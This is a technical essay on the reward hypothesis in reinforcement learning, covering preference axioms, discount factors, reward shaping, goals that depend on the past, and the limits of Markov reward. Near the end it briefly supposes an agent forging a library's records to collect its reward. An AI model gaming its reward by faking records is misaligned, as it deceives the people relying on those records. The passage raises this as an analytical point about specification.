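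Varying multipliers allow some surprising preferences. Suppose a journey has two legs, each with a scenic and a plain route. On the first leg, the scenic route has a reward of 2 and a multiplier of 0.1, and the plain route has a reward of 1 and a multiplier of 3. On the second leg, the scenic route has a reward of 4 and the plain route has a reward of 3. The traveller prefers the scenic route on either leg taken alone, and prefers it on the second leg whichever route they took first. Yet they prefer the all-plain journey, worth 1 + 3 × 3 = 10, to the all-scenic journey, worth 2 + 0.1 × 4 = 2.4.

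A stronger axiom, additivity, excludes this. Let τ₁ and τ₂ be trajectories that end in the same state, let L and M start from that state, and let N and K be any lotteries. Then

p(τ₁·L) + (1 − p)N ≿ p(τ₁·M) + (1 − p)K

exactly when the same comparison holds with τ₂ in place of τ₁. N and K work like weights on a balance. They measure how much better L is than M, and under additivity that amount is the same after every beginning.

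The multiplier must then be 1. Any agent is indifferent between ½τ + ½ε and ½ε + ½τ, which are the same lottery. Additivity allows us to put t in front of the τ on the left and the ε on the right:

½(t·τ) + ½ε ∼ ½t + ½τ

With u(ε) = 0, the utilities satisfy r(t) + m(t)u(τ) = r(t) + u(τ), so m(t) = 1 whenever u(τ) is nonzero. The utility of a trajectory is then the unweighted sum of its rewards.

### Temporal indifference

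Bowling and colleagues use one axiom to cover both plain and discounted sums. They first show how to compare differences in value using preferences alone. A is better than B by the same amount as C is better than D exactly when the agent is indifferent between a 50/50 chance of A or D and a 50/50 chance of B or C. Lotteries with unequal probabilities can show that one difference is a multiple of another.

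Their axiom, Temporal γ-Indifference, attaches a number γ(t) between 0 and 1 to each transition. It holds when t·A is better than t·B by γ(t) times as much as A is better than B. In terms of lotteries, with γ short for γ(t):

1/(1 + γ) (t·A) + γ/(1 + γ) B ∼ 1/(1 + γ) (t·B) + γ/(1 + γ) A

The equation for rewards follows in a few lines. Choose the scale so that u(ε) = 0, and define r(t) as u(t), the utility of the history that contains t and nothing else. Let A be a history h and let B be ε. Taking utilities on both sides and multiplying by 1 + γ(t) gives

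u(t·h) + γ(t)u(ε) = u(t) + γ(t)u(h)

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

Applying this repeatedly gives u(t₁t₂t₃) = r(t₁) + γ(t₁)r(t₂) + γ(t₁)γ(t₂)r(t₃), a discounted sum in which each step has its own discount factor. Conversely, if the equation holds, then u(t·h) − γ(t)u(h) equals r(t) for every history h. Setting this expression equal for two histories and rearranging gives the axiom.

Suppose a fair coin will decide whether an agent gets a good history or a dull one, and before the flip the agent must choose which history to put a tedious step before. The step is equally likely to happen either way, so the choice only affects which history it delays. An agent with γ = 1 is indifferent, however much better the good history is. An agent with γ below 1 would rather delay the dull one.

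Bowling and colleagues prove that, given the other four axioms, temporal indifference with γ = 1 is equivalent to additivity. They also state that temporal indifference is equivalent to memorylessness if γ(t) may be any non-negative number, but their proof assumes that γ(t) is positive. If γ(t) = 0, as at the end of an episode, the agent is indifferent between t·A and t·B even when it prefers A to B, which memorylessness doesn't allow.

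### From stated preferences to rewards

A small example shows how preferences determine r and γ. Suppose the owner of the can-collecting robot cares about two transitions: c, in which the robot collects a can, and x, in which its battery runs flat and somebody has to rescue it. The owner prefers c to the empty history, so let u(ε) = 0 and u(c) = 1. The owner then states three indifferences.

| Option | Equally good lottery | Result |
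|---|---|---|
| one can | two cans with probability 5/8, otherwise nothing | u(cc) = 1.6 |
| nothing | one can with probability 3/4, otherwise a rescue | u(x) = −3 |
| a rescue, then a can | nothing with probability 1/10, otherwise a rescue | u(xc) = −2.7 |

The rewards are the utilities of single transitions, r(c) = 1 and r(x) = −3. The discount factors follow from the equation for u(t·h). Solving 1.6 = 1 + γ(c) × 1 gives γ(c) = 0.6, and solving −2.7 = −3 + γ(x) × 1 gives γ(x) = 0.3. This owner therefore cares less about what happens after a rescue than after a can.

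These four numbers fix the utility of every longer history. Two cans followed by a rescue are worth 1 + 0.6 × (1 + 0.6 × (−3)) = 0.52, so the owner should prefer them to nothing. A can, then a rescue, then another can are worth 1 + 0.6 × (−2.7) = −0.62, so the owner should prefer nothing to them. The owner should also be indifferent between a rescue followed by two cans, worth −2.52, and a lottery with a 16% chance of nothing and an 84% chance of a rescue. If the owner names different percentages, their preferences break at least one of the axioms.

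Bowling and colleagues give an algorithm that does this for any finite set of transitions. It uses preferences about each transition taken once and taken twice in a row, and its running time grows slightly faster than the number of transitions.

### Discount factors that vary

Most reinforcement learning tasks use one discount factor throughout. *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (Pitis, 2019) argues that a fixed factor can't represent all the preferences that we might consider rational. The paper considers preferences over pairs of a state and a policy rather than over histories, and it adds axioms to von Neumann and Morgenstern's.

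Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, restates the result using an axiom of dynamic consistency. The agent prefers action a followed by plan Π to action a followed by plan Ω exactly when it prefers Π to Ω on average over the states that a leads to. Together with the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, this yields

V(s, aΠ) = R(s, a) + γ(s, a) E[V(s′, Π)]

where aΠ means taking a and then following Π. Consistency ensures that a doesn't change which plan is better, but it leaves open how much the difference between the plans matters after a. The discount factor γ(s, a) measures this as a ratio of two differences in utility. Changing the zero point or the unit of the scale leaves such a ratio the same, so nobody can remove a varying discount factor by rescaling. The robot's owner has a ratio of 0.6 after a can and 0.3 after a rescue, and no single γ represents both. Even ordinary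 tasks with an end depart from a constant factor, as Bowling and colleagues note, because the factor drops to zero at termination.

Murphy interprets the discount factor as a chance of survival, which also works for factors that vary, as long as they stay below 1. If the robot's run never ended on its own, the owner's factor of 0.3 after a rescue would be equivalent to a 70% chance that the run stops there.

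Factors above 1 have no such interpretation, but Pitis allows them for "amplifying" actions such as investments. In his example, there is one state with two actions, a safe one with reward 10 and discount factor 0.5, and a risky one with reward −25 and factor 2. Always taking the safe action is worth 10 / (1 − 0.5) = 20. Taking one risky action first is worth −25 + 2 × 20 = 15, and taking two first is worth −25 + 2 × 15 = 5. With n risky actions first, the total is 25 − 5 × 2ⁿ, which falls without limit as n grows. In his 2019 paper, Pitis rules out such processes with an axiom of horizon continuity, under which the far future eventually stops mattering whatever the policy. Bowling and colleagues instead restrict γ(t) to the range from 0 to 1.

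### Uniqueness and shaping

The theorem makes r unique except for the choice of unit, because setting u(ε) = 0 fixes the zero point. Yet adding a constant to every reward in an endless discounted task doesn't change how policies rank, and neither does potential-based shaping, which Ng and colleagues analysed in 1999.

Shaping gives a learner extra rewards for progress towards a distant goal. The designer chooses a potential Φ(s) for each state and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Over n steps, the discounted additions cancel in pairs:

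Σₜ γᵗ [γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)] = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

In this sum, t again counts steps. If γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, the term γⁿΦ(sₙ) shrinks to zero as n grows. This leaves −Φ(s₀), which is the same for every policy that starts in s₀.

In the three-room process with γ = 0.9, let the kitchen have a potential of 2 and the other rooms a potential of 0.

| Step | Original reward | Addition | Shaped reward |
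|---|---|---|---|
| hall to kitchen | 0 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| kitchen to hall | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| hall to office | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| office to hall | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A trip to the kitchen and back earns 1.8 − 0.9 × 2 = 0, as it did before, so an endlessly walking robot should still turn towards the office every time. But a single step from the hall to the office, which originally earned more than a single step to the kitchen, now earns less. Shaping has reversed a preference between finite histories without affecting the ranking of endless policies. The theorem of Bowling and colleagues fixes the reward because it starts from preferences over all finite histories, including short ones. A ranking of endless policies contains less information, so many rewards fit it.

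Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh derive potentials differently, by considering an agent that cares about the result but not the route, as in chess or tennis but not gymnastics. Their axiom for such an agent, path-obliviousness, is stronger than additivity. It makes the utility of a trajectory from s to s′ equal to φ(s′) − φ(s) for some potential φ, so any trajectory that returns to its starting state has zero utility. Undiscounted shaping rewards also sum to φ(s′) − φ(s). Adding them to a task with γ = 1 therefore changes the agent's preferences about where its trajectory ends, unless all the possible end states have the same potential.

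Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, compare rewards to syntax and preferences to semantics. A reward of 7 has no meaning until it refers to a preference, just as a string of letters has no meaning by itself. They describe shaping as a change of form that preserves meaning. Their example is a runner who wants to finish the Boston marathon in under four hours and, for motivation, aims each day to beat the previous day's time. Unless slower days count against the runner, the best plan is to improve and slip back repeatedly. "Meaning" here refers to optimal behaviour, which shaping preserves. If the meaning of a reward is instead a preference over finite histories, shaping changes it.

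### Assumptions beyond the axioms

Bowling and colleagues also interpret the reward hypothesis by assuming that goals are preferences over lotteries of finite histories, defined without reference to any environment. The preferences must therefore rank histories that the agent's actual environment could never produce.

Policies can run for ever, so comparing them by their finite histories requires a rule. A policy π₁ is at least as good as π₂ if there is some length N such that, at every length from N onwards, the agent likes the histories of π₁ at least as much as those of π₂. This rule can compare policies on endless tasks without discounting, even when the totals are infinite, because the policy with the higher average reward per step eventually has the higher total reward at every length.

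The rule can also fail to rank two policies. Suppose one policy's running total goes 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, while another's goes 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on. Neither stays ahead, so neither is at least as good as the other, even though the agent's preferences between histories are complete at every length. Abel and Ho call the rule a natural view of what it is to prefer a policy, but only one of several.

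Under the same rule, two policies that produce the same probability distribution over histories must be equally good. This rules out one kind of counterexample from *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, in which a goal favours one of two policies that differ only in how they act in a state the agent never reaches.

Another assumption concerns whose observations count. If the agent has its own goal, it must be able to compute its reward from its latest observation and action. If the goal belongs to a designer, the histories consist of the designer's observations, which may include more than the agent sees. The theorem still applies, but the reward is now a function of what the designer observes. So that the agent still receives a single number per step, as is usual, Bowling and colleagues have the designer send rewards that already include the discount. The robot's owner would then send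 1 for a can at the start, 0.6 for a can after another can and 0.3 for a can after a rescue. The owner's reward depends only on the current transition, but the number the robot receives also depends on what happened before.

### Randomness by chance and by choice

Many reinforcement learning agents are designed to randomise their actions. Let Q(s, a) be the value of taking action a in state s and then continuing. A softmax or Boltzmann policy chooses a with probability proportional to exp(βQ(s, a)), so a larger β favours higher-valued actions more strongly. Such agents commonly maximise reward plus an entropy bonus, H(π)/β, where H(π) = −Σₐ π(a | s) log π(a | s) is largest when all actions are equally likely.

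The entropy bonus conflicts with the independence axiom. If two actions are each worth 1, the axiom requires a fair coin toss between them to be worth 1 as well. With the bonus and β = 1, the toss is worth 1 + log 2 ≈ 1.69.

Pitis proposes to apply independence only to chance, meaning randomness that the environment imposes, and to use other axioms for choice. One is that the relative odds of two actions depend only on the difference between their values and not on what else is available. Another is that the probability of choosing an action depends only on how much value the agent would lose if that action disappeared. In the example, removing either action lowers the value from 1.69 to 1, and each action has a probability of one half. Pitis adds the conditions that better actions have higher probability and that improving an action never lowers the value of the choice. With at least three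 actions and discount factors below 1, the axioms force the softmax policy and the value

V(s) = (1/β) log Σₐ exp(βQ(s, a))

which includes exactly the entropy bonus.

Pitis acknowledges that the condition linking probability to lost value is strong and that the proof depends heavily on it. His axioms also assume that being able to choose has value. An agent that satisfies them may prefer making a random choice to having the environment make the same choice with the same probabilities. In the framework of Bowling and colleagues, both options give the same lottery over histories, so the agent cannot prefer one to the other. The entropy bonus therefore conflicts with both the independence axiom and their account of what a goal is.

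The softmax policy also differs from strict maximisation when actions amplify future value. In Pitis's example of safe and risky actions, a strict maximiser never takes the risky action and has a value of 20. A softmax agent takes it with nonzero probability, and for β below about 0.38 its value has no finite solution. Horizon continuity avoids this problem by ruling out the example.

### Vindication or restatement

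Bowling and colleagues present their theorem as a complete list of the conditions under which the reward hypothesis holds, not as a confirmation or refutation of it. There is some reason to call the theorem a restatement. Deriving u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h) from the temporal indifference axiom takes a few lines, as does the converse, so anyone who doubts that goals are discounted sums will probably doubt the axiom too.

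Still, the conditions are easier to judge than the original slogan. Memorylessness, which is temporal indifference without the upper limit on γ, concerns whether the past should change the ranking of possible futures. A person can judge this for a particular goal without thinking about rewards. The upper limit of 1 is harder to justify, since Pitis's investments look like reasonable things to want.

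The answer also depends on what counts as a goal. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh observe that if the goal is to follow one particular deterministic, memoryless policy, the hypothesis is trivially true, because the designer can give a reward of 1 for each action that agrees with the policy and −1 for any other. The axioms are demanding only when a goal must rank every pair of lotteries.

In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan accept the theorem and use it to criticise the hypothesis. (Abel is an author of both papers.) They argue that expressing a goal as a reward on states forces it to obey all five axioms, which isn't always appropriate. They object mainly to completeness, because a walk on the beach and a breakfast may have no common measure, and some philosophers say the same about happiness and justice. They also object that independence excludes risk-sensitive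 goals. They recommend keeping rewards while staying open to other ways of expressing goals.

Choosing between the walk and the breakfast doesn't show that an agent has a complete ranking, though a defender could argue that having to act forces it to rank them somehow. An agent that is indifferent between the two would prefer the walk after any small improvement to it, whereas an agent that finds them incomparable may still have no preference. Bowling and colleagues had already distinguished indifference from the absence of a preference, and noted that economists have versions of utility theory without completeness. The dispute is thus about which goals people and agents really have, which can't be settled mathematically.

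Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, reply to the criticism by extending it. They too accept the theorem on its own terms, but argue that living things break the axioms. Evolution produces organisms in separate niches, such as grass and grasshoppers, and nothing makes one better than the other. They conclude that an organism's ultimate goal, to persist and reproduce, has no complete ordering and that no scalar reward can represent it. (They also argue that bodily needs with lethal limits act as constraints, which can violate independence.)

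The argument from niches is weak. Grass and grasshoppers have no common ranking, but it doesn't follow that a grasshopper's own preferences are incomplete. Hamidi and Deacon describe survival as a threshold that an organism either meets or fails. This threshold gives a complete ordering with two levels, which can be represented by a utility of 1 for meeting it and 0 for failing. To refute completeness, they would have to show that the ways of surviving are incomparable rather than equally good.

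Abel and Ho regard the theorem as a translation between preferences and rewards. The translation depends on a rule for combining rewards into values and a rule for turning values into preferences, so different rules can lead to different conclusions about what rewards can express. For example, Abel and Ho list average reward as more expressive than a reward on states, but Bowling and colleagues' definition of a cumulative sum already includes average reward.

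The reward hypothesis is false as a claim about all goals and a fixed set of states, even when no values are incomparable. Counting delivered cups gives every coffee history a utility, so the coffee goal satisfies all four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms. But the goal violates temporal indifference when the state is only the current room, because the same step into the office is worth 1 after one history and 0 after another.

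## Why can a reward on states not express a goal that depends on the past?

The theorem of Bowling and colleagues shows that no reward on rooms can rank every lottery over coffee histories correctly. The robot's owner may want something much weaker, a reward that makes bringing coffee the best thing the robot can do. No reward on rooms does this in the three-room example either, and the proof uses only averages.

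### Why no reward on rooms favours delivery

The fastest way to deliver is to walk office, hall, kitchen, hall and then start again. If the reward depends only on the room, this four-step cycle has an average reward per step of

(R(office) + 2R(hall) + R(kitchen)) / 4

A robot that shuttles between office and hall averages (R(office) + R(hall)) / 2, and one that shuttles between kitchen and hall averages (R(kitchen) + R(hall)) / 2. The average for delivering is the mean of these two, and a mean can't be larger than both numbers, so at least one of the shuttles earns as much as delivering, whatever rewards the owner picks. If she sets the office reward higher than the kitchen reward, the robot earns more by shuttling between office and hall without coffee than by delivering. If she sets the kitchen reward higher, it earns more by going back to the kitchen with a cup already in hand. If she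 makes them equal, all three robots earn the same average.

Rewards on steps don't help. Every walk from the hall is a string of two-step round trips. Let x be the total reward for going to the kitchen and back, and y the total for going to the office and back. Delivering averages (x + y) / 4 per step, and the shuttles average x / 2 and y / 2, so the same argument applies. Discounting only changes the weights. If x and y include the discount within each trip, a robot that delivers for ever from the hall has a return of

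(x + γ²y) / (1 − γ⁴) = [1 / (1 + γ²)] × [x / (1 − γ²)] + [γ² / (1 + γ²)] × [y / (1 − γ²)]

which is a weighted mean of the two shuttles' returns. At γ = 0.9 the weights are 0.55 and 0.45.

Researchers usually make the simpler point that the same step into the office earns a reward of 1 after one history and 0 after another. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about an agent on a 12-by-9 grid, where the agent's position alone can't determine the reward.

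This shows that the obvious reward for the task isn't Markov, but a different reward that is Markov can sometimes lead to the same behaviour. Suppose the three-room robot starts in the hall and can take only three steps. With a reward of 3 for leaving the kitchen and 1 for entering the office, going from the hall to the kitchen, back to the hall and then to the office earns 4, and the next best route earns 3. A Markov reward is therefore enough to get a single delivery by a deadline.

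With seven steps the robot can deliver twice, but no reward on steps makes that the best plan unless the reward can also depend on the number of steps left. Let c be the reward for the last step into the office. Two deliveries earn 2x + y + c. Three trips to the kitchen followed by a walk to the office earn 3x + c, so delivering twice is better only if y is larger than x. Three trips to the office followed by another walk there earn 3y + c, so delivering twice is better only if x is larger than y, which contradicts the first condition.

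### The cost in behaviour

Suppose the owner stops rewarding rooms and instead gives the robot a reward of 1 for every cup that reaches the office. This reward creates the right incentive, but a memoryless policy can't maximize it. If the policy is also deterministic, the robot turns the same way every time it is in the hall and delivers at most one cup.

A coin helps. If the robot turns towards the office with probability q, it needs 1 / (1 − q) round trips on average to reach the kitchen after a delivery, and then 1 / q more to reach the office. Each trip takes two steps, so the average time between deliveries is

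2 / (1 − q) + 2 / q

This is smallest at q = ½, where it equals 8. A robot that remembers whether it is carrying a cup needs only 4.

| Rule in the hall | Average reward per step | Steps per delivery |
|---|---|---|
| always kitchen | x / 2 | never delivers repeatedly |
| always office | y / 2 | never delivers repeatedly |
| toss a fair coin | (x + y) / 4 | 8 on average |
| alternate | (x + y) / 4 | 4 |

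The robot that tosses a coin and the robot that alternates take each step equally often, so they earn the same average reward under every reward on steps. But the alternating robot delivers twice as much coffee. No reward on steps makes tossing a coin the only best policy either, because it is a best policy only when both steps earn the same reward (x = y), and then every policy is equally good.

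The loss can be far worse than a factor of two. In *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan describe an agent that can't tell two states apart. In each state, one action earns R and moves the agent to the other state, while the other action earns −R and leaves it where it is. The action that earns R is different in the two states. A deterministic memoryless agent earns R at most once and −R at every step after that. An agent that tosses a fair coin averages zero, and one that can see the state earns R at every step. R can be any size, so the gaps between these three agents can be too. An agent that alternates its actions earns −R at most once.

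### Order and novelty

The coffee goal depends on the order of events. So does a task in *Beyond Sliding Windows* (2025), in which an agent must collect key A before key B and then go to a door. Whether a reward on states can express this depends on what the state includes. If the state lists the keys that the agent holds, a penalty for picking up B without A is an ordinary Markov reward. If it contains only the agent's position, the state at the door is the same for either order, so the reward cannot distinguish them.

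Even "achieve G" has several meanings, most of which depend on the past. In *Rewarding Behaviors*, Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove distinguish these meanings by writing rewards as formulas in a logic that can refer to the past. A designer may reward every moment at which G holds, only the first such moment, every moment after G first holds, or G at most once in every k steps. A reward on states can express only the first of these options, which encourages the agent to keep G true all the time and so doesn't suit someone who wants the post brought in once a day.

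Limits on repetition belong to a wider family of goals in which a second visit is worth less than the first. Prajapat, Mutný and colleagues (2023), in *Submodular Reinforcement Learning*, consider a drone that surveys gorilla nests. Once it has covered an area, flying over neighbouring areas adds little information. They model such goals with a function F on sets of visited states that has diminishing returns:

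F(A ∪ {v}) − F(A) ≥ F(B ∪ {v}) − F(B) whenever A is contained in B and v is not in B

Adding v to the smaller set helps at least as much as adding it to the larger one. In another example, an agent collects items of several kinds and gets credit only for the first few of each kind. If the limit is two, a third item of the same kind is worth nothing. An ordinary sum of rewards is the special case in which v adds the same amount to every set.

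The same problem arises if the three-room robot's owner wants it to inspect both side rooms within four steps. Inspecting each room once earns x + y, which can't be larger than both 2x and 2y, the rewards for inspecting the same room twice.

Prajapat and colleagues prove that such goals are also hard to pursue. Under a common assumption in complexity theory, no fast algorithm can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best possible total in every case, even in a deterministic environment. But the agent doesn't always need to remember its earlier visits, even though the value of a new visit depends on them. Prajapat and colleagues include the time step in the state, and in a deterministic environment with a fixed start, a policy that uses only the place and the time can do as well as one that uses the full history, because an agent with a fixed plan has always been in the same places by step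 10. The coffee robot could likewise deliver using only a clock, by entering the kitchen at steps 1, 5 and 9 and the office at steps 3, 7 and 11.

### Commitments and fair shares

Past events can also change what an agent should do next. Bacchus and colleagues imagine a robot that earns a reward for delivering coffee only if somebody asked for it, perhaps within the last few steps. Their logic can also reduce the reward for slower deliveries, with three units for coffee that arrives one step after the request, two units after two steps and one after three. In *Online Learning of Non-Markovian Reward Models* (2020), an office robot asks people whether they want their mail or a doughnut, and must remember who answered and what they asked for.

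A promise is similar, except that the agent creates the claim itself. Suppose two people each have a copy of the same book on their desk. One bought it, and the other borrowed it and promised to return it by Friday. A description of the desks doesn't distinguish the two people, but only the borrower ought to return the book. The claim ends when the borrower keeps the promise, so returning the book a second time achieves nothing.

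Fairness is often a goal of this kind, because what someone should get now depends on what everyone has already had. *Remembering to Be Fair* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2023) compares two ways of sending 80,000 vaccines to two countries over four months. Under the first plan, country A receives 20,000 in each of the first two months and country B receives 20,000 in each of the last two. Under the second, both countries receive 10,000 every month. The final totals are equal, but under the first plan A is ahead by 20,000 after one month, 40,000 after two and 20,000 after three. Getting vaccines earlier may save lives, so a fair distributor would want to check the balance along the way. Alamdari and colleagues note that COVAX, the international programme for sharing Covid vaccines, used past allocations as an input when calculating new ones.

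Running totals would be enough to judge the vaccine plans at any moment, but a state doesn't always contain them. In another example from the same paper, somebody hands out 24 doughnuts to three children, who eat them immediately, so the doughnuts left on the table don't show which child has had the most.

### Success that leaves no record

In *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept*, Ngo imagines an author who hopes to write a book that finds a reader in every one of the next thousand years. The world need not contain enough information at any single moment to settle whether the author has succeeded. In year 600, there may be no evidence of whether anybody read the book in year 300, or somebody may have falsified the records.

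A reward of 1 for each year in which somebody reads the book counts the years with readers, but the author wants an unbroken run. If nobody reads the book in year 599, the goal has failed and a reader in year 600 can't change that, yet the reward for year 600 is still 1. After 999 unbroken years, the last year determines whether the goal is met, and the reward for a reader that year is also 1. A penalty for each missed year has the same defect, because the penalty for the second miss is as large as for the first. Ending the task at the first miss would work, but only because "ended" is then a state that records the miss.

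Rohin Shah, another AI researcher, suggested a second example to Ngo. Someone wants to play a great song from beginning to end, and wouldn't be satisfied to play the final note while falsely believing that they had played the rest. In both cases the final note sounds the same and the player believes they played the whole song, and the only difference is whether they did.

### Habits, disappointment and fear

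Economists have long built dependence on the past into their models of people. Haskell sets out several of these models side by side. In one model of habit formation, a person enjoys consumption c only to the extent that it exceeds a habit stock z:

utility this period = u(c − z), next habit stock = αz + (1 − α)c

The number α, between 0 and 1, measures how slowly habits change. Take α = 0.5, a starting habit of 4 and, for simplicity, a utility of c − z. Someone who consumes 6 and then 10 gets 2 in the first period. Their habit rises to 5, so they get 5 in the second period and 7 in total. Someone who consumes 10 and then 6 gets 6 in the first period. Their habit rises to 7, so they get −1 in the second period and 5 in total. Both consume the same amounts in a different order, so an undiscounted reward on consumption alone can't favour the rising sequence, and with ordinary discounting it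 would favour the falling one. The past can also have the opposite effect, as in a model where a stock of durable goods makes later consumption more enjoyable.

In other models, people's attitude to risk depends on the past. Haskell cites a 2015 paper by David Dillenberger and Kareen Rozen that gives axioms for a person whose risk attitude depends on earlier disappointments and elations, measured against targets that the model itself generates. In one of Haskell's own examples, people seek risk while their wealth is below a target and avoid it once their wealth is above the target. With the formula he uses and a risk parameter of −1 below the target and 1 above it, a fair coin toss between utilities of 0 and 1 is worth as much as a certain 0.62 to someone below the target and a certain 0.38 to someone above it.

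These are exact descriptions of how a person might be, but they are not evidence that people are like that. They are also hard to test, as another of Haskell's examples shows. After a disaster, an anxious person may become cautious because they now think another disaster is likely, or because anxiety itself is unpleasant. Their behaviour may look the same in both cases. In the first case the past has changed only what the person expects, which a reward on states allows, whereas in the second it has changed what they want.

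### Duties and virtues

Ngo thinks that deontologists, who judge conduct by duties, and virtue ethicists, who judge it by character, are better described as caring about trajectories than about states. He adds that almost everybody relies on deontology or virtue ethics to some extent.

Ngo's claim goes too far for many duties, at least if it is meant to cover Markov rewards, which can depend on the action as well as the state. Lying happens at a particular moment, so a Markov reward can penalize it. Keeping promises, returning favours and making amends are better examples for Ngo because these duties depend on the past. An agent can't owe amends, for instance, unless it has done something wrong.

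A penalty for lying still doesn't prohibit lying. Suppose each lie reduces the reward by 10, without discounting, and an agent can avoid telling five lies next week by telling one today. The agent will lie today, because it loses 10 instead of 50. Many deontologists would refuse. This disagreement has little to do with the past, and defining utility over trajectories instead of states doesn't settle it. A utility that penalizes every lie in a trajectory is also higher if the agent lies today, while some other utility on trajectories is higher if the agent refuses. Since a utility on trajectories can be made to fit any choice at all, finding one that fits the refusal is weak support for the view that deontologists care about trajectories.

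Virtue is also harder to classify than Ngo suggests. Courage can be a lasting disposition, which a sufficiently detailed state could include. Loyalty more plausibly depends on the past, because people owe it to particular people with whom they share a history. Duty and virtue aren't the only concerns that involve history. Someone who judges the two vaccine plans purely by their results still has to know who received what in each month.

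### Traces of the past

A defender of rewards on states can reply that the present already contains the past, as physical traces and memories. For the coffee robot, adding one bit to the state to record whether there is a cup in its gripper would remove the problem. Ngo mentions a proposal by the researcher Eric Drexler for AI services that may use only a limited amount of time and resources. Ngo says that individual states can't express such a limit, but a state that includes a reliable clock and fuel gauge can.

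The reply works when any two histories that end in the same state give the agent the same reasons for what to do next. The coffee robot whose state was only a room does not meet this condition, so the reply depends on defining the robot's state differently.

Ngo considers the objection that the laws of physics are reversible, so the exact state of the universe fixes everything that has ever happened. He answers that expectations about advanced AI shouldn't rest on physics at that level of detail, and that preferences over such states would have all the problems of preferences over trajectories. For example, the traveller who goes round the three cities returns to San Francisco older, perhaps sunburned, and with memories of the trip. If those details count as part of the state, the traveller has never been in the same state twice. A reward on states can then favour any route, so limiting rewards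 to states excludes none of them.

Counting memories as part of the state is less extreme, and Ngo thinks coherence arguments require it. Otherwise, an agent that leaves a good state for a bad one to learn something and then returns would seem to have ended up where it started and gained nothing.

But memories and records can be wrong, and small errors accumulate over a long history. If a library recorded each year of Ngo's thousand correctly with an independent probability of 0.999, the chance that all thousand entries were right would be only about 37%. Parac and colleagues address a version of this problem in robots, whose sensors may miss an event or detect one that never happened. Most earlier methods for learning which events matter to a task assumed perfect detection, so a false detection could cause the agent to learn the wrong task. Their method estimates the probability that the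 agent has reached each stage of the task. In tests with noisy sensors, it did about as well as methods that started from a hand-written description of the task, and better than neural networks that had to learn what to remember.

Better estimates don't help when the reward depends on the record itself. A player who falsely remembers playing the whole song is in the same remembered state as one who really played it, so both get the same reward. An agent rewarded for a library register that shows a thousand years of readers could write a book that people read for that long or forge the entries, and forging them may well be easier.

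## Which tasks can a reward on a given set of states express?

No reward on rooms makes delivering coffee the robot's best plan. Abel and colleagues asked more generally which tasks a Markov reward can express in a given environment. An environment here consists of the states, actions, transition probabilities, start state and discount factor. In their setup, a designer, Alice, uses a reward to convey a task to an agent, Bob, so the answer depends on what counts as a task.

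### Three kinds of task

Researchers often identify a task with a goal or with one best policy. Abel and colleagues think this leaves too much out. In their example, a textbook grid of four by three cells has a goal in one cell and a fire in another. "Reach the goal as quickly as possible" doesn't specify whether walking into the fire is worse than standing at the start forever. They propose three richer definitions of a task.

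| Task | What Alice specifies | When a reward realises the task |
|---|---|---|
| set of acceptable policies | which deterministic, memoryless policies are good | all good policies have the highest possible value from the start state, and all others have less |
| ordering of policies | which of two policies is better, or that they tie, for as many pairs as she likes | the values from the start state are in the same order |
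| ordering of trajectories | the same for trajectories of N steps | the discounted returns are in the same order |

An ordering of trajectories can express fairly detailed wishes, such as reaching the goal safely within thirty steps or, failing that, reaching a halfway point within twenty.

The first definition also has a looser version, in which good policies may differ in value as long as each has a higher value than every bad policy.

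Abel and colleagues prove that for each kind of task, some environment has a task of that kind that no Markov reward realises. Abel and Ho later restate this informally as a claim about every finite environment. That is too strong, because in an environment with only one state, Alice can realise any set of acceptable policies by giving a reward of 1 for the actions she accepts and 0 for the rest.

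### Two counterexamples

One example has two rooms, left and right, each with a red button and a green button. The agent starts in the left room and presses one button at every step. A deterministic, memoryless policy picks one button for each room, so there are four such policies. "Red–green" presses red in the left room and green in the right.

In the first counterexample, neither button opens the door, so the agent never reaches the right-hand room. Alice accepts only the policy green–red. No reward can rank it above green–green, because the two policies differ only in what the agent would do in that room and so earn the same return.

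In the second, either button takes the agent to the other room, and Alice wants a different button in each room. She accepts red–green and green–red and rejects the other two. With γ = 0.9, the agent makes 5.26 discounted visits to the left room and 4.74 to the right, whatever it presses. The value of red–green is therefore

V(red–green) = 5.26 R(left, red) + 4.74 R(right, green)

and the other three values have the same form. Adding them in pairs gives

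V(red–green) + V(green–red) = V(red–red) + V(green–green)

because each side contains all four rewards once, with the same weights. Suppose both good policies have the highest possible value, V∗. The bad policies then add up to 2V∗, and since neither can be worth more than V∗, both are worth exactly V∗. The looser version fails too, because two numbers can't both be larger than two others with the same sum.

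The two versions give different answers if Alice rejects only green–green. Any reward that gives the other three policies equal value also gives green–green that value, so no reward satisfies the stricter version. But a reward of 1 for red and 0 for green gives red–red a value of 10, red–green 5.26, green–red 4.74 and green–green 0. This satisfies the looser version, because all three accepted policies have a higher value than green–green.

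Alice can rank the four policies without ties in 24 ways, and rewards can express 8 of them. If red–red is best, red must be the better button in each room, so green–green is worst. Likewise, whichever policy is best, its opposite is worst, and the other two can come in either order.

The problem remains when we judge trajectories. Over two steps, the return is a reward for the first press plus 0.9 times a reward for the second, so the same pairs have equal sums.

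Abel and colleagues add that the task of pressing different buttons remains inexpressible whatever the transition probabilities or the discount factor. This follows from a classical fact about improving policies. An agent can move from any policy to any policy that is optimal in every state by changing its action in one state at a time, without ever lowering the policy's value. Some deterministic policy is optimal in every state, and if a reward expressed the task, that policy would be one of Alice's two. Changing her other policy into it one state at a time passes through red–red or green–green, which would then be at least as good as her other policy, so the reward would not rank both of her policies above the ones she rejects.

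### A test for sets of optimal policies

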